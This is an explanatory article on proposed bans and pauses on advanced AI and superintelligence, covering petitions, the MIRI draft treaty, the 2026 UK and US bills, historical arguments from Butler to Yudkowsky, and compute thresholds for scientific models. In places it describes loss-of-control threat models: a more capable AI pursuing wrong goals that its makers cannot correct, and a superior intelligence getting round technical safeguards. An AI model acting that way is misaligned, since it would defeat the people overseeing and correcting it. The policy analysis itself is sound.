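# Banning Advanced AI and Computing Research: What a Ban Would Cover and Whether It Could Work

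## What a ban on advanced AI means and who has proposed one

A ban on advanced artificial intelligence would be a law or treaty that forbids building, and in most versions running, AI systems beyond some level of capability. No country has passed one. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed bans in forms ranging from a one-sentence petition to a full draft treaty, and in September 2026 members of the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills. Most of the recent proposals aim at artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. No such system exists yet. Many leading AI companies aim to build one within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

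The main argument for a ban is that people could lose control of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that an automated process, rather than engineers writing line by line, determines an AI's behaviour. The process sets billions of internal numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the system will do in a new situation. If a system built this way became more capable than its makers and pursued the wrong goals, they might be unable to correct it. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Opponents of a ban argue that it would slow useful science,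 that nobody can define the forbidden system precisely, and that a country which stops alone gives up its lead.

People use the word "ban" loosely to cover both bans and pauses. Strictly, a ban has no end date, while a pause ends on a set date or once some condition is met. "Halt" can mean either.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers need chips, algorithms and data. The chips are specialised processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which cost roughly $31,000 each in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Frontier work takes thousands of them. The algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for adjusting it. The data is mostly text, computer code and images.

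Training combines the three. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out roughly random. The chips run a passage of text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over a vast body of text. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of them is the model's training compute.

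The model from this first stage can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, on human ratings, or on problems whose solutions a computer can check, until it follows instructions, reasons through long problems and operates other software. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. One answer takes very little computing compared with training, but a company with millions of users needs many chips for inference, and it can use the same chips for training.

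A ban can act on any of these inputs, but some are much easier to control than others. Chips are the easiest because they are physical, expensive and specialised, and come from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count them. A law can also restrict the data centers that house them, as proposed in the title of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. Algorithms are ideas and easy to copy, so a law has to act on the people who develop and publish them. Scher and colleagues think this is unavoidable, because under a cap on training alone, better algorithms would keep making models more capable with the same training compute. Better data has a similar effect, and data may be the hardest input to control, since text is also easy to copy and ordinary firms hold large amounts of it for ordinary business reasons.

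Training is an attractive target for a ban because a large run uses thousands of chips at once. But if a rule covered only the first stage of training, someone could still make an existing model more capable through post-training. The American bill would address this by also barring developers from modifying or fine-tuning the covered systems during its pause, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing AI, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training, even though both run on the same kind of hardware.

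### Four things a ban might prohibit

The widest possible ban would cover powerful computers in general. It would take away the supercomputer a national weather service uses for its forecasts, whether or not the forecasters use any AI.

A ban on all AI research would let the weather service keep its computer but stop a hospital team from training a small model to find tumours in scans. Nobody in this debate fears such a model, which has no general abilities and needs very little computing power.

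A ban on frontier training would affect the next general-purpose chatbot but not the hospital. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that people use for ordinary questions and programming, took about four times the compute that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. The treaty would prohibit a new training run of that size, even if the developer only wanted a better programming assistant.

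A ban on superintelligence only would, in principle, catch none of these. That makes it the easiest to support, and the two most recent campaigns have chosen it. But somebody would have to recognise the forbidden system before it exists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set their limit low. Other proposals also restrict more than superintelligence itself. The American bill joins its ban to a pause on a much larger class of systems, and the British one would let the government restrict "precursors", the capabilities or activities that could lead to superintelligence. So a proposal can stop a good deal of frontier training even if its title mentions only superintelligence.

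### The proposals since 2023

- March 2023: signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, ask all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- October 2025: the same institute's petition calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it.
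- November 2025: a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training, tracks AI chips and restricts research leading towards ASI.
- 8 September 2026: the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduces the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and it would create criminal offences to back a ban on developing ASI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a law firm's news report.
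- 23 and 24 September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has staff and safety rules.

The 2023 letter was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute wrote that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and wanted laboratories to redirect their research towards making existing systems safer and easier to understand. It asked them to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter cites precedents of technologies that society has held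 back, including human cloning and the alteration of inheritable human genes.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. By 5 May, the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

No general pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and the letter indeed gives no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time; it released that model in August 2025. Musk went on to found an AI company, xAI. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would continue without him. Some critics, such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, thought the letter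 was sensationalist and distracted from harms AI was already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that the pause should be indefinite, since learning to make such systems safe might take decades.

The October 2025 petition moved partway towards Yudkowsky's position. It replaced the six-month limit with two conditions, that scientists agree and that the public approves. Strictly speaking, that makes it a pause, though nearly everyone calls it a ban. The text is thirty words long and does not name anyone to decide whether the conditions have been met. Its brevity probably helped it attract an unusual mix of signatories. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon beside Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. The Future of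 Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The MIRI draft tries to set out what such a prohibition would require. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and they acknowledge its drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would bear losses, and the controls could open some paths to authoritarian rule. They argue that ASI warrants a ban because a failure could be impossible to recover from, though they say bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology.

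### Where matters stand in December 2026

Neither bill has become law, and the British one has little prospect of doing so. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning one proposed by an individual MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons note that such bills very rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*) reported that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

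The bill's second reading, the first opportunity for a full debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November, according to the legal news service Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. That debate seems unlikely to have taken place, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate due on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use the later debate to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for Britain to press for international cooperation through its G20 presidency.

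The Senate and House versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, went to committees. Both bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. Sanders plans to reintroduce the legislation in the next Congress, according to International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, published on 3 December.

Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress after winning the midterm elections of 3 November, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported. This will end the Republican majority that commentators in September saw as an obstacle. But Trump remains president and can veto a bill, and his administration opposes what it calls overly burdensome regulation and has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators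 if all vote. The morning after the election, Democrats had at least 228 House seats and 54 Senate seats, with several races undecided, according to Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*.

It is also unclear whether Democrats want to fight for a ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, has called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda from the first day, The Standard reports. But Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, told reporters after the election that Democrats would focus on the cost of living.

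Sanders spoke on the Senate floor on 2 December, after Anthropic had said that it would delay training its next frontier model. He called AI a "national emergency" and asked for both the pause and the ban. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he also said AI could benefit health care and scientific research. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists the polling he cited, in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities and 81% believed that Congress does too little to regulate AI. A person can hold both views without wanting superintelligence banned.

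### Three senses of "feasible"

People arguing about whether a ban could work often confuse three separate claims. A ban is technically possible if some set of steps would prevent the forbidden system, provided everyone carried them out. It is enforceable if authorities could detect and stop someone who tried to cheat. It is politically attainable if governments would adopt it and keep it in force.

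The 2023 letter was technically easy to comply with, since a laboratory could do so by not starting its next training run. It had no means of enforcement beyond asking governments to step in, and it failed politically within months. Scher and colleagues call their own draft "technically sufficient" to prevent ASI if governments put it into effect today, but say the political will does not yet exist. They also warn that further advances in AI could make the same measures less effective.

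The three also conflict with each other. Giving inspectors constant access to every large data centre would make cheating harder, but it would also make an agreement harder to reach. A British government that wanted a ban would need only a majority in Parliament to pass one, but British police could not enforce it against a laboratory in California. Sobel's bill would therefore require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition.

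## Early proposals to give up AI or powerful computers

The English writer Samuel Butler called for the destruction of all machinery in 1863, almost a century before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". Later writers asked for less, largely because broad bans would take away things people cannot do without. Some wanted to give up a few fields of research, others wanted to limit processors, and the most recent wanted to limit only the largest training runs.

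### Samuel Butler and the 271-year limit

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In June 1863 the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius" and later included in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). The letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and bred by the people who keep improving them. Butler expects people to become the machines' domestic animals, as horses and dogs are ours, so he wants every machine destroyed. He argues that any objection that this is impossible proves people are already enslaved.

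It is hard to know how seriously to take Butler's letter. Two years later he published an article that took the opposite view, describing machines as extra limbs that people have added to their bodies. But the letter is a useful starting point because it proposes the broadest possible ban. With no exceptions, nobody would have to decide which machines are dangerous, but even crowbars would be banned, since a lever is a machine.

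Butler recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) to be written. The narrator finds a country whose people destroyed their advanced machines centuries earlier, after reading a treatise on the danger. The treatise's writer has given up on destroying every machine, because without machines "we should become extinct in six weeks". He concludes that people should destroy as many as they can do without, which requires someone to decide which ones those are.

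The author cannot use danger, the natural test, to decide which machines to destroy, because he doesn't think any existing machine is dangerous. In *The Book of the Machines*, the chapter that opens the treatise, he says that he fears only the speed at which machines are changing, so he would destroy the more advanced ones even though he admits that they are harmless in themselves. The restrictions on "precursors" in the British bill of 2026 rest on the same reasoning.

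In the same chapter, the author asks "Who can draw the line?" He is asking where consciousness begins, and whether a steam engine might have a little of it, but his examples also matter for a ban. He says an eggshell holds an egg just as an egg-cup holds the shell, so the shell is as much a machine as the cup. If there is no natural boundary around machines, lawmakers have to create one in order to ban them.

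The Erewhonians ban machines according to when they were invented. In *The Machines*, the chapter that closes the treatise, the author calls for an immediate stop to mechanical progress and the destruction of all improvements from the last 300 years. He says this is a compromise, as he would have preferred 500. The country then argues for several years about a kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, that washerwomen use. The authorities finally rule that it is dangerous, and all parties settle on 271 years, which is just long enough to include it. The dispute over this one machine determined the cutoff, and the theory of machine evolution gives no reason to choose 271 years over 260.

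Gillott (2011) points out in *Death by Mangle* that the mangle was the oldest machine the Erewhonians destroyed. He adds that poor people in Victorian England who had a mangle could earn a living by taking in laundry and stay out of the workhouse. The machine that caused the most argument was one that poor people depended on and that seemed an unlikely threat to the human race.

A cutoff date is at least practical, because officials can look up when a machine was invented but can't know whether its descendants will take over the world. A modern compute threshold similarly uses a measurable quantity in place of a danger that nobody can measure. Both rules will cover some harmless things just inside the line and miss some dangerous ones just outside it.

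Butler's characters suffer greatly because of their ban. The treatise warns that suddenly withdrawing steam power would be like doubling the population without adding any food. A civil war follows and is said to kill half the country. The opponents of machines win with the best weapons available, including several they invent during the fighting. Afterwards they burn the engineering books and wreck the workshops, but about three centuries later scholars work out from hidden fragments what the old machines did. The ban survives this discovery because by then nobody wants the machines back. A novel is not evidence of what would happen in a real country, but Butler foresaw that the enforcers might want the forbidden technology for themselves and that knowledge is hard to destroy.

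### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known modern case in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an article in Wired in April 2000. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The products of these fields could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a germ, a tiny machine or a robot that reproduces could spread out of control.
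2. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, which kept them in the hands of governments. The new technologies need mostly knowledge, so small groups or individuals could misuse them.
3. By about 2030, computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which Joy thought would be enough for a robot as intelligent as a person.
4. Defences would not save us, because a shield strong enough to stop self-copying machines would itself be dangerous.
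5. Therefore people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous.

Joy called this relinquishment, and he meant giving up knowledge as well as products. A press report on the website of IATP, an American agriculture and trade policy institute, quotes his definition, which includes "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". According to the report, his main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and he believed verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

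The biological weapons precedent shows that a government can give up one use of a science, but Joy needed to show that the world can give up the science itself. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 but continued microbiology, including research on defences against those weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed in 1972, then ran a large secret weapons programme for years.

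Joy was also vague about where the limits would fall. He had spent his career writing software and designing processors, and he wrote that he was uncomfortable about building tools that might help replace the human species. But he didn't say which of those tools he would have given up.

### Kurzweil's reply

Joy had started worrying about intelligent machines after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who welcomed them. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the right response. He gave a fuller version in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Set out in the same way as Joy's, the argument is:

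1. Dangerous technologies grow out of thousands of small advances, and most of these are harmless and useful. Nanotechnology, for example, is where the long effort to make everything smaller ends up.
2. There is therefore no separate project to cancel. To stop the field, a government would have to stop nearly all technical progress, and only a totalitarian one could do that.
3. Forbidden research would continue in secret among less responsible people, while responsible scientists would lose the means to develop defences.
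4. Giving up whole fields would also mean giving up cures for people who are ill now.
5. Therefore broad relinquishment is both unworkable and wrong, but people can and should give up particular dangerous applications.

Kurzweil accepts what he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example is a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, that researchers agree not to build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Such a rule would not restrict the rest of nanotechnology. Kurzweil also proposed that any self-copying machine should have to get its instructions from a secure central computer, so that someone could cut them off.

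The first premise is the most convincing. The second is too strong, because democracies forbid some research, such as cloning people, without becoming totalitarian. Kurzweil could correctly reply that these bans are fine-grained.

But he had no such rule for AI. He admitted that his safeguards for nanotechnology work only because the tiny machines are stupid, and that a system more intelligent than its makers would find a way around them. He hoped that AI would absorb good values from a free and tolerant society. He also argued that the economy would grind to a halt without the AI already in use, but that is an objection to banning all AI, not to banning superintelligence. He and Joy agreed more than their exchange suggests, since both thought that technical safeguards might fail against a superior intelligence. Neither said what a law against building one would prohibit.

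Other critics attacked the assumption that everyone would comply. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Joy by the transhumanist philosopher Max More, dismisses global relinquishment as "obviously unrealistic". In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis argued that countries could not verify an agreement to limit AI, because it has both civilian and military uses and researchers can easily hide their work. He wanted governments to support safe AI so that it would arrive before dangerous AI.

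### Limiting computers

If nobody can inspect ideas, perhaps a ban should control computers instead. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed this in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*, an essay first published in 2008. He argued that a computer able to program as well as a person could improve itself and would soon be far more intelligent than people. Natural selection would then favour the AIs that were best at surviving, whether or not they had any use for us. He proposed limiting the production of ever more powerful computers so that any AI would lack processing power.

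Berglas thought this was urgent because he believed computers were already almost powerful enough to run a dangerous AI. A limit on future machines alone would then come too late, so he wanted new processors made weaker and existing ones destroyed. His proposal would have taken computers from scientists, hospitals and banks as well as AI researchers.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and researcher, thought it would be better to apply the limit to chip factories. His essay *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) concludes that governments could regulate these factories to delay whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Emulation would take enormous computing power, so it depends on Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Moore's law depends in turn on new factories, which cost billions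 of dollars. Each generation of factories costs more than the one before, so fewer and fewer companies can afford to build them.

Branwen's proposal improved on Berglas's because a few factories are much easier to find than a billion computers, and nobody would have to confiscate anything. Present-day proposals to control AI chips rely on the same concentrated supply. But in 2012 the leading factories made processors for every purpose, so slowing them down would also have slowed progress in phones, weather forecasting and scientific computing. Branwen's argument also depends on hardware being the bottleneck. That is plausible for a brain emulation, which has to reproduce much biological detail. It is less certain for an AI designed from scratch, because a clever enough program might run on existing chips.

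### Reasons for doubt

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed all of these proposals in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. They concluded that relinquishment is not viable, mainly because no society has ever permanently given up a technology as general and widely useful as AGI would be, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect this to change. They added that relinquishment has the same problems as regulation, only worse.

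They did generally support regulating AGI research, partly because other technologies have come under international control and partly because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst outcomes. Their argument from history counts against giving up AI for good, but it has less force against a pause or a ban on one kind of system that leaves other AI in use. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence, because few governments have ever tried.

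Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, raised a more practical difficulty in *Human Compatible* (2019). Much of the progress towards general AI happens on whiteboards, as researchers pose and solve mathematical problems. Nobody knows in advance which ideas and equations to forbid, and even if somebody did, a law against them would be very hard to enforce. The progress also often comes from people working on something else. A researcher trying to improve medical diagnosis or a game-playing program may find a method that works on almost any problem. Russell also thought that the economic value of human-level AI, which he put at thousands of trillions of dollars, would make its development very difficult to stop.

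Russell, who takes the danger of AI seriously, is applying Kurzweil's point about small advances to AI research. This is a strong objection to banning that research, but it is consistent with his signing the 2023 letter asking for a pause. The letter asked laboratories to stop certain training runs, which require a building full of chips, while research ideas can be worked out on a whiteboard.

### Yudkowsky's cap on training

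Yudkowsky set out his alternative to that letter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published in March 2023. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power allowed for training a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of war.

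People remember the article for the airstrikes, and it goes further than the other proposals to enforce a ban, but it would prohibit much less than Berglas's. Yudkowsky's ceiling applies to training AI, so a person could keep a laptop and a meteorologist could keep a supercomputer, provided that nobody used it for a forbidden run. He considered one exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. He wanted to avoid the kind of argument that the Erewhonians had for years about their mangle.

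Such a narrow ban would have made little sense in 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the present boom in AI, on two graphics cards made for video games. Training took five to six days, and an inspector could not have told their computer from one used for gaming. Developers then found that training models with more computing power improved them fairly predictably. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. AlexNet's two cards could perform roughly 3 × 10¹² operations a second at their peak, so the same work would have taken them about 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years. To finish in weeks, a developer needs thousands of specialised chips in one place and enough power to run them.

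A limit on the largest training runs answers several of the early objections, at least for now. Frontier AI turned out to need expensive equipment, as nuclear weapons do, whereas Joy assumed that dangerous technologies would need only knowledge. McGinnis's worry about hidden research is weaker because a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. The limit doesn't cover the whiteboard work that Russell described, which spares most researchers but also leaves them free to find more efficient methods. It also need not take away the machines that Butler's author thought people could not live without.

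The objections about motive are as strong as before, because human-level AI would still be worth an enormous amount to whoever built it. The precedent that Sotala and Yampolskiy noted was missing still doesn't exist. Yudkowsky proposes using force against countries that refuse to comply, but governments may not be willing to do so. Computing power is also only a proxy for danger, as a machine's age was in Erewhon.

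Better algorithms are the hardest problem because they would force governments to keep lowering the limit on computing. If improvements halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, governments would have to cut the limit by a factor of about a thousand in ten years and a million in twenty to keep the same systems out of reach. At some point the limit would cover computers that universities, small firms and eventually individuals own. The ban would then need either the restrictions on research that Russell thought unworkable or the restrictions on ordinary computers that Berglas proposed.

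## What science, data storage and electronics depend on

The dependence argument against banning AI is that science and industry rely on intelligent software they could not quickly replace, and that a ban would take this software away. If both claims are true, a ban would stop laboratories, telephone networks and factories as well as AI companies.

Kurzweil argued for the first premise in a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*. If all the intelligent software in the world suddenly stopped working, he wrote, "modern civilization would grind to a halt". His examples include programs that route emails and phone calls, read electrocardiograms, land aircraft, invest money and control industrial processes. In the book, he adds that search engines and games routinely use techniques that were still research projects a decade earlier.

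This was a fair description of 2005, but it is an argument only against a ban on all AI. The programs on Kurzweil's list were tiny by present standards, and none could have come near even the lower of the two thresholds in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would let developers train below 10²² FLOP without approval, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Kurzweil put the supercomputers of the time at 100 trillion calculations a second. A machine of that speed would take about three years to perform 10²² operations and about three centuries to perform 10²⁴.

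The second premise also depends on what "AI" means. Telephone networks route calls by fixed rules that engineers wrote, some of them in the 1950s. A modern program that reads electrocardiograms has often learned its rules from labelled recordings, but it can do nothing else. A frontier model can attempt almost any task. A law can also treat existing systems differently from new ones. The Erewhonians destroyed machines they already had, while Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI but forbid training anything larger. So the harm from a ban depends on how many useful systems are general and how many need to be made larger.

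### Learned models in science

Proteins are the most famous case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts it from the chain. The program compares the chain with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on known structures then turns such clues into coordinates for the atoms.

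DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest whose organisers hold back newly measured protein structures until everyone has submitted predictions. The program's typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published more than 200 million predicted structures. The Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, reported in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 had submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Part of the difference may be because productive laboratories adopt new tools sooner. A ban on training would not remove the published predictions, because scientists already have them on their computers.

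Learned models forecast the weather with much less computation than conventional methods. For a conventional forecast, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, uses the laws of physics to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day in question. A learned model replaces these calculations with predictions based on decades of past weather. Its developers adjust its weights until it can use the current state of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later. Forecasters feed each prediction back in as the next starting point, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps.

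The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a model of this kind, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025. It reported that AIFS beat its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%, and needed about a thousand times less energy to make a forecast. But ECMWF kept the physics-based model running too, partly because it showed finer detail. AIFS also relied on physical models, which helped produce both the reconstruction of past weather it was trained on and the estimate of current conditions from which each forecast started. Forecasters could still work without learned models, though they would lose some accuracy and use more energy, but they could make hardly any forecasts without powerful computers.

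Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, use machine learning models because they have too much data to keep. Bunches of protons cross in the Large Hadron Collider up to 40 million times a second. At CMS, one of the two largest experiments, custom electronics keep the data from roughly one crossing in 400 and must make each selection within about four microseconds. Most of the selection rules are fixed, such as keeping any crossing that produces a particle of a certain type above a certain energy. Since 2024, CMS has also run a small neural network called AXOL1TL, which physicists trained on ordinary collisions. It gives high scores to data that look different from those collisions, so the experiment can record things that nobody thought to write a rule for.

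ATLAS, the other large experiment, has measured how much a better learned model helps. Its physicists need to recognise jets, or sprays of particles, that come from bottom quarks, because the Higgs boson often decays into those quarks. In 2025 they reported results for GN2, which uses the transformer, the same network design as a chatbot. When set to find 70% of the bottom-quark jets in real collisions, GN2 cut the number of charm-quark jets mistaken for them by a factor of 3.5 compared with the previous algorithm, and the number of jets from lighter particles by a factor of 1.8. The previous algorithm was also a neural network, so these gains came from research into better designs. A ban that limited only the size of training runs would not affect GN2, but one that restricted research on transformers might.

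### The training compute of scientific models

Researchers usually estimate training compute in one of two ways. For models that learn from sequences, such as text or DNA, they multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (small pieces of sequence) the model reads, then by six, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For other models, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed and the length of the training run. The second method gives an upper limit, since chips often reach only 30 to 50% of their top speed.

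ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, is the one that commentators on compute limits tend to worry about. Its largest version has 98 billion weights, and its developers reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, took even more compute. Its developers trained its 40 billion weights on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the first method gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ceilings in the table come from the hardware and training times that each model's developers reported. GraphCast is a weather model from Google DeepMind, and AlphaFold 3 extends AlphaFold 2 to predict how proteins bind to DNA and drugs. The table includes DeepSeek-R1, a general model, for comparison.

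| Model | Use | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²²? | Above 10²⁴? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein structure | At most 8 × 10²¹ | No | No | No |
| AIFS (2024 version) | Weather | At most 1.2 × 10²² | Probably not | No | No |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather | At most 2.1 × 10²² | Uncertain | No | No |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Proteins with DNA and drugs | At most 1.4 × 10²³ | Almost certainly | No | No |
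| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Protein design | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Just | No |
| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | Reading and designing DNA | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | General | About 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No |

A limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, would cover none of these. The treaty's limit at 10²⁴ would cover ESM3 and Evo 2. ESM3 exceeds that limit by only 7%, so its developers could have complied by stopping training slightly early, probably with little effect on the result. The Arc Institute would have had to cut Evo 2's training by more than half.

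It is unclear how much biology would lose from this. ESM3's developers used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one, and found that the largest version was much better than the smaller ones at designing proteins to specification. But protein language models' scores on ProteinGym, a public test of how well models predict the effects of mutations, stopped improving beyond a few billion weights. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion weights and took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, well under the treaty's lower threshold.

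Scher and colleagues want explicit exceptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. A protein model like ESM3 seems to qualify, since it cannot write software or make plans, and Yudkowsky briefly considered an exemption for this kind of system. But people also worry that someone might use a biological model to design a pathogen. For this reason, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences above 10²³ FLOP, while the threshold for most other models was 10²⁶. Exempting ESM3 would therefore be safe if legislators wanted only to prevent superintelligence, but it might not be if they also wanted to prevent engineered pandemics.

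The treaty's limits on training methods could also delay scientific models such as AlphaFold 3. Developers of a model that size would need approval, and inspectors would check that they used only approved training methods and no new algorithms. Scher and colleagues include this check because a new algorithm in a medium-sized run would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. But AlphaFold 3 improved on its predecessor largely because DeepMind changed the method, replacing the part that produces the coordinates with a diffusion model, a technique familiar from image generators. Under the treaty, a team with the same idea would have to wait until the authorities had approved diffusion for that purpose. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but in fields such as structural biology that would depend on how quickly officials approved new methods.

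### Scientific computers built from AI chips

Scientists who never train a model may still need the chips that a ban would control. A modern supercomputer often combines ordinary processors (CPUs) with accelerators, which are mostly GPUs of the kind that AI developers use. TOP500 (2026) ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. On its latest list, published on 16 November, 291 of the 500 machines have accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The June list included 107 machines with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, 62 with the older Ampere chips and 32 with AMD's Instinct chips, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

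The accelerated machines also tend to be faster. The Next Platform (2025) calculated that they provided 86.2% of the list's combined performance in November 2025. The share is probably lower now, because the machine that took first place in June has no accelerators and accounts for about 11% of the total.

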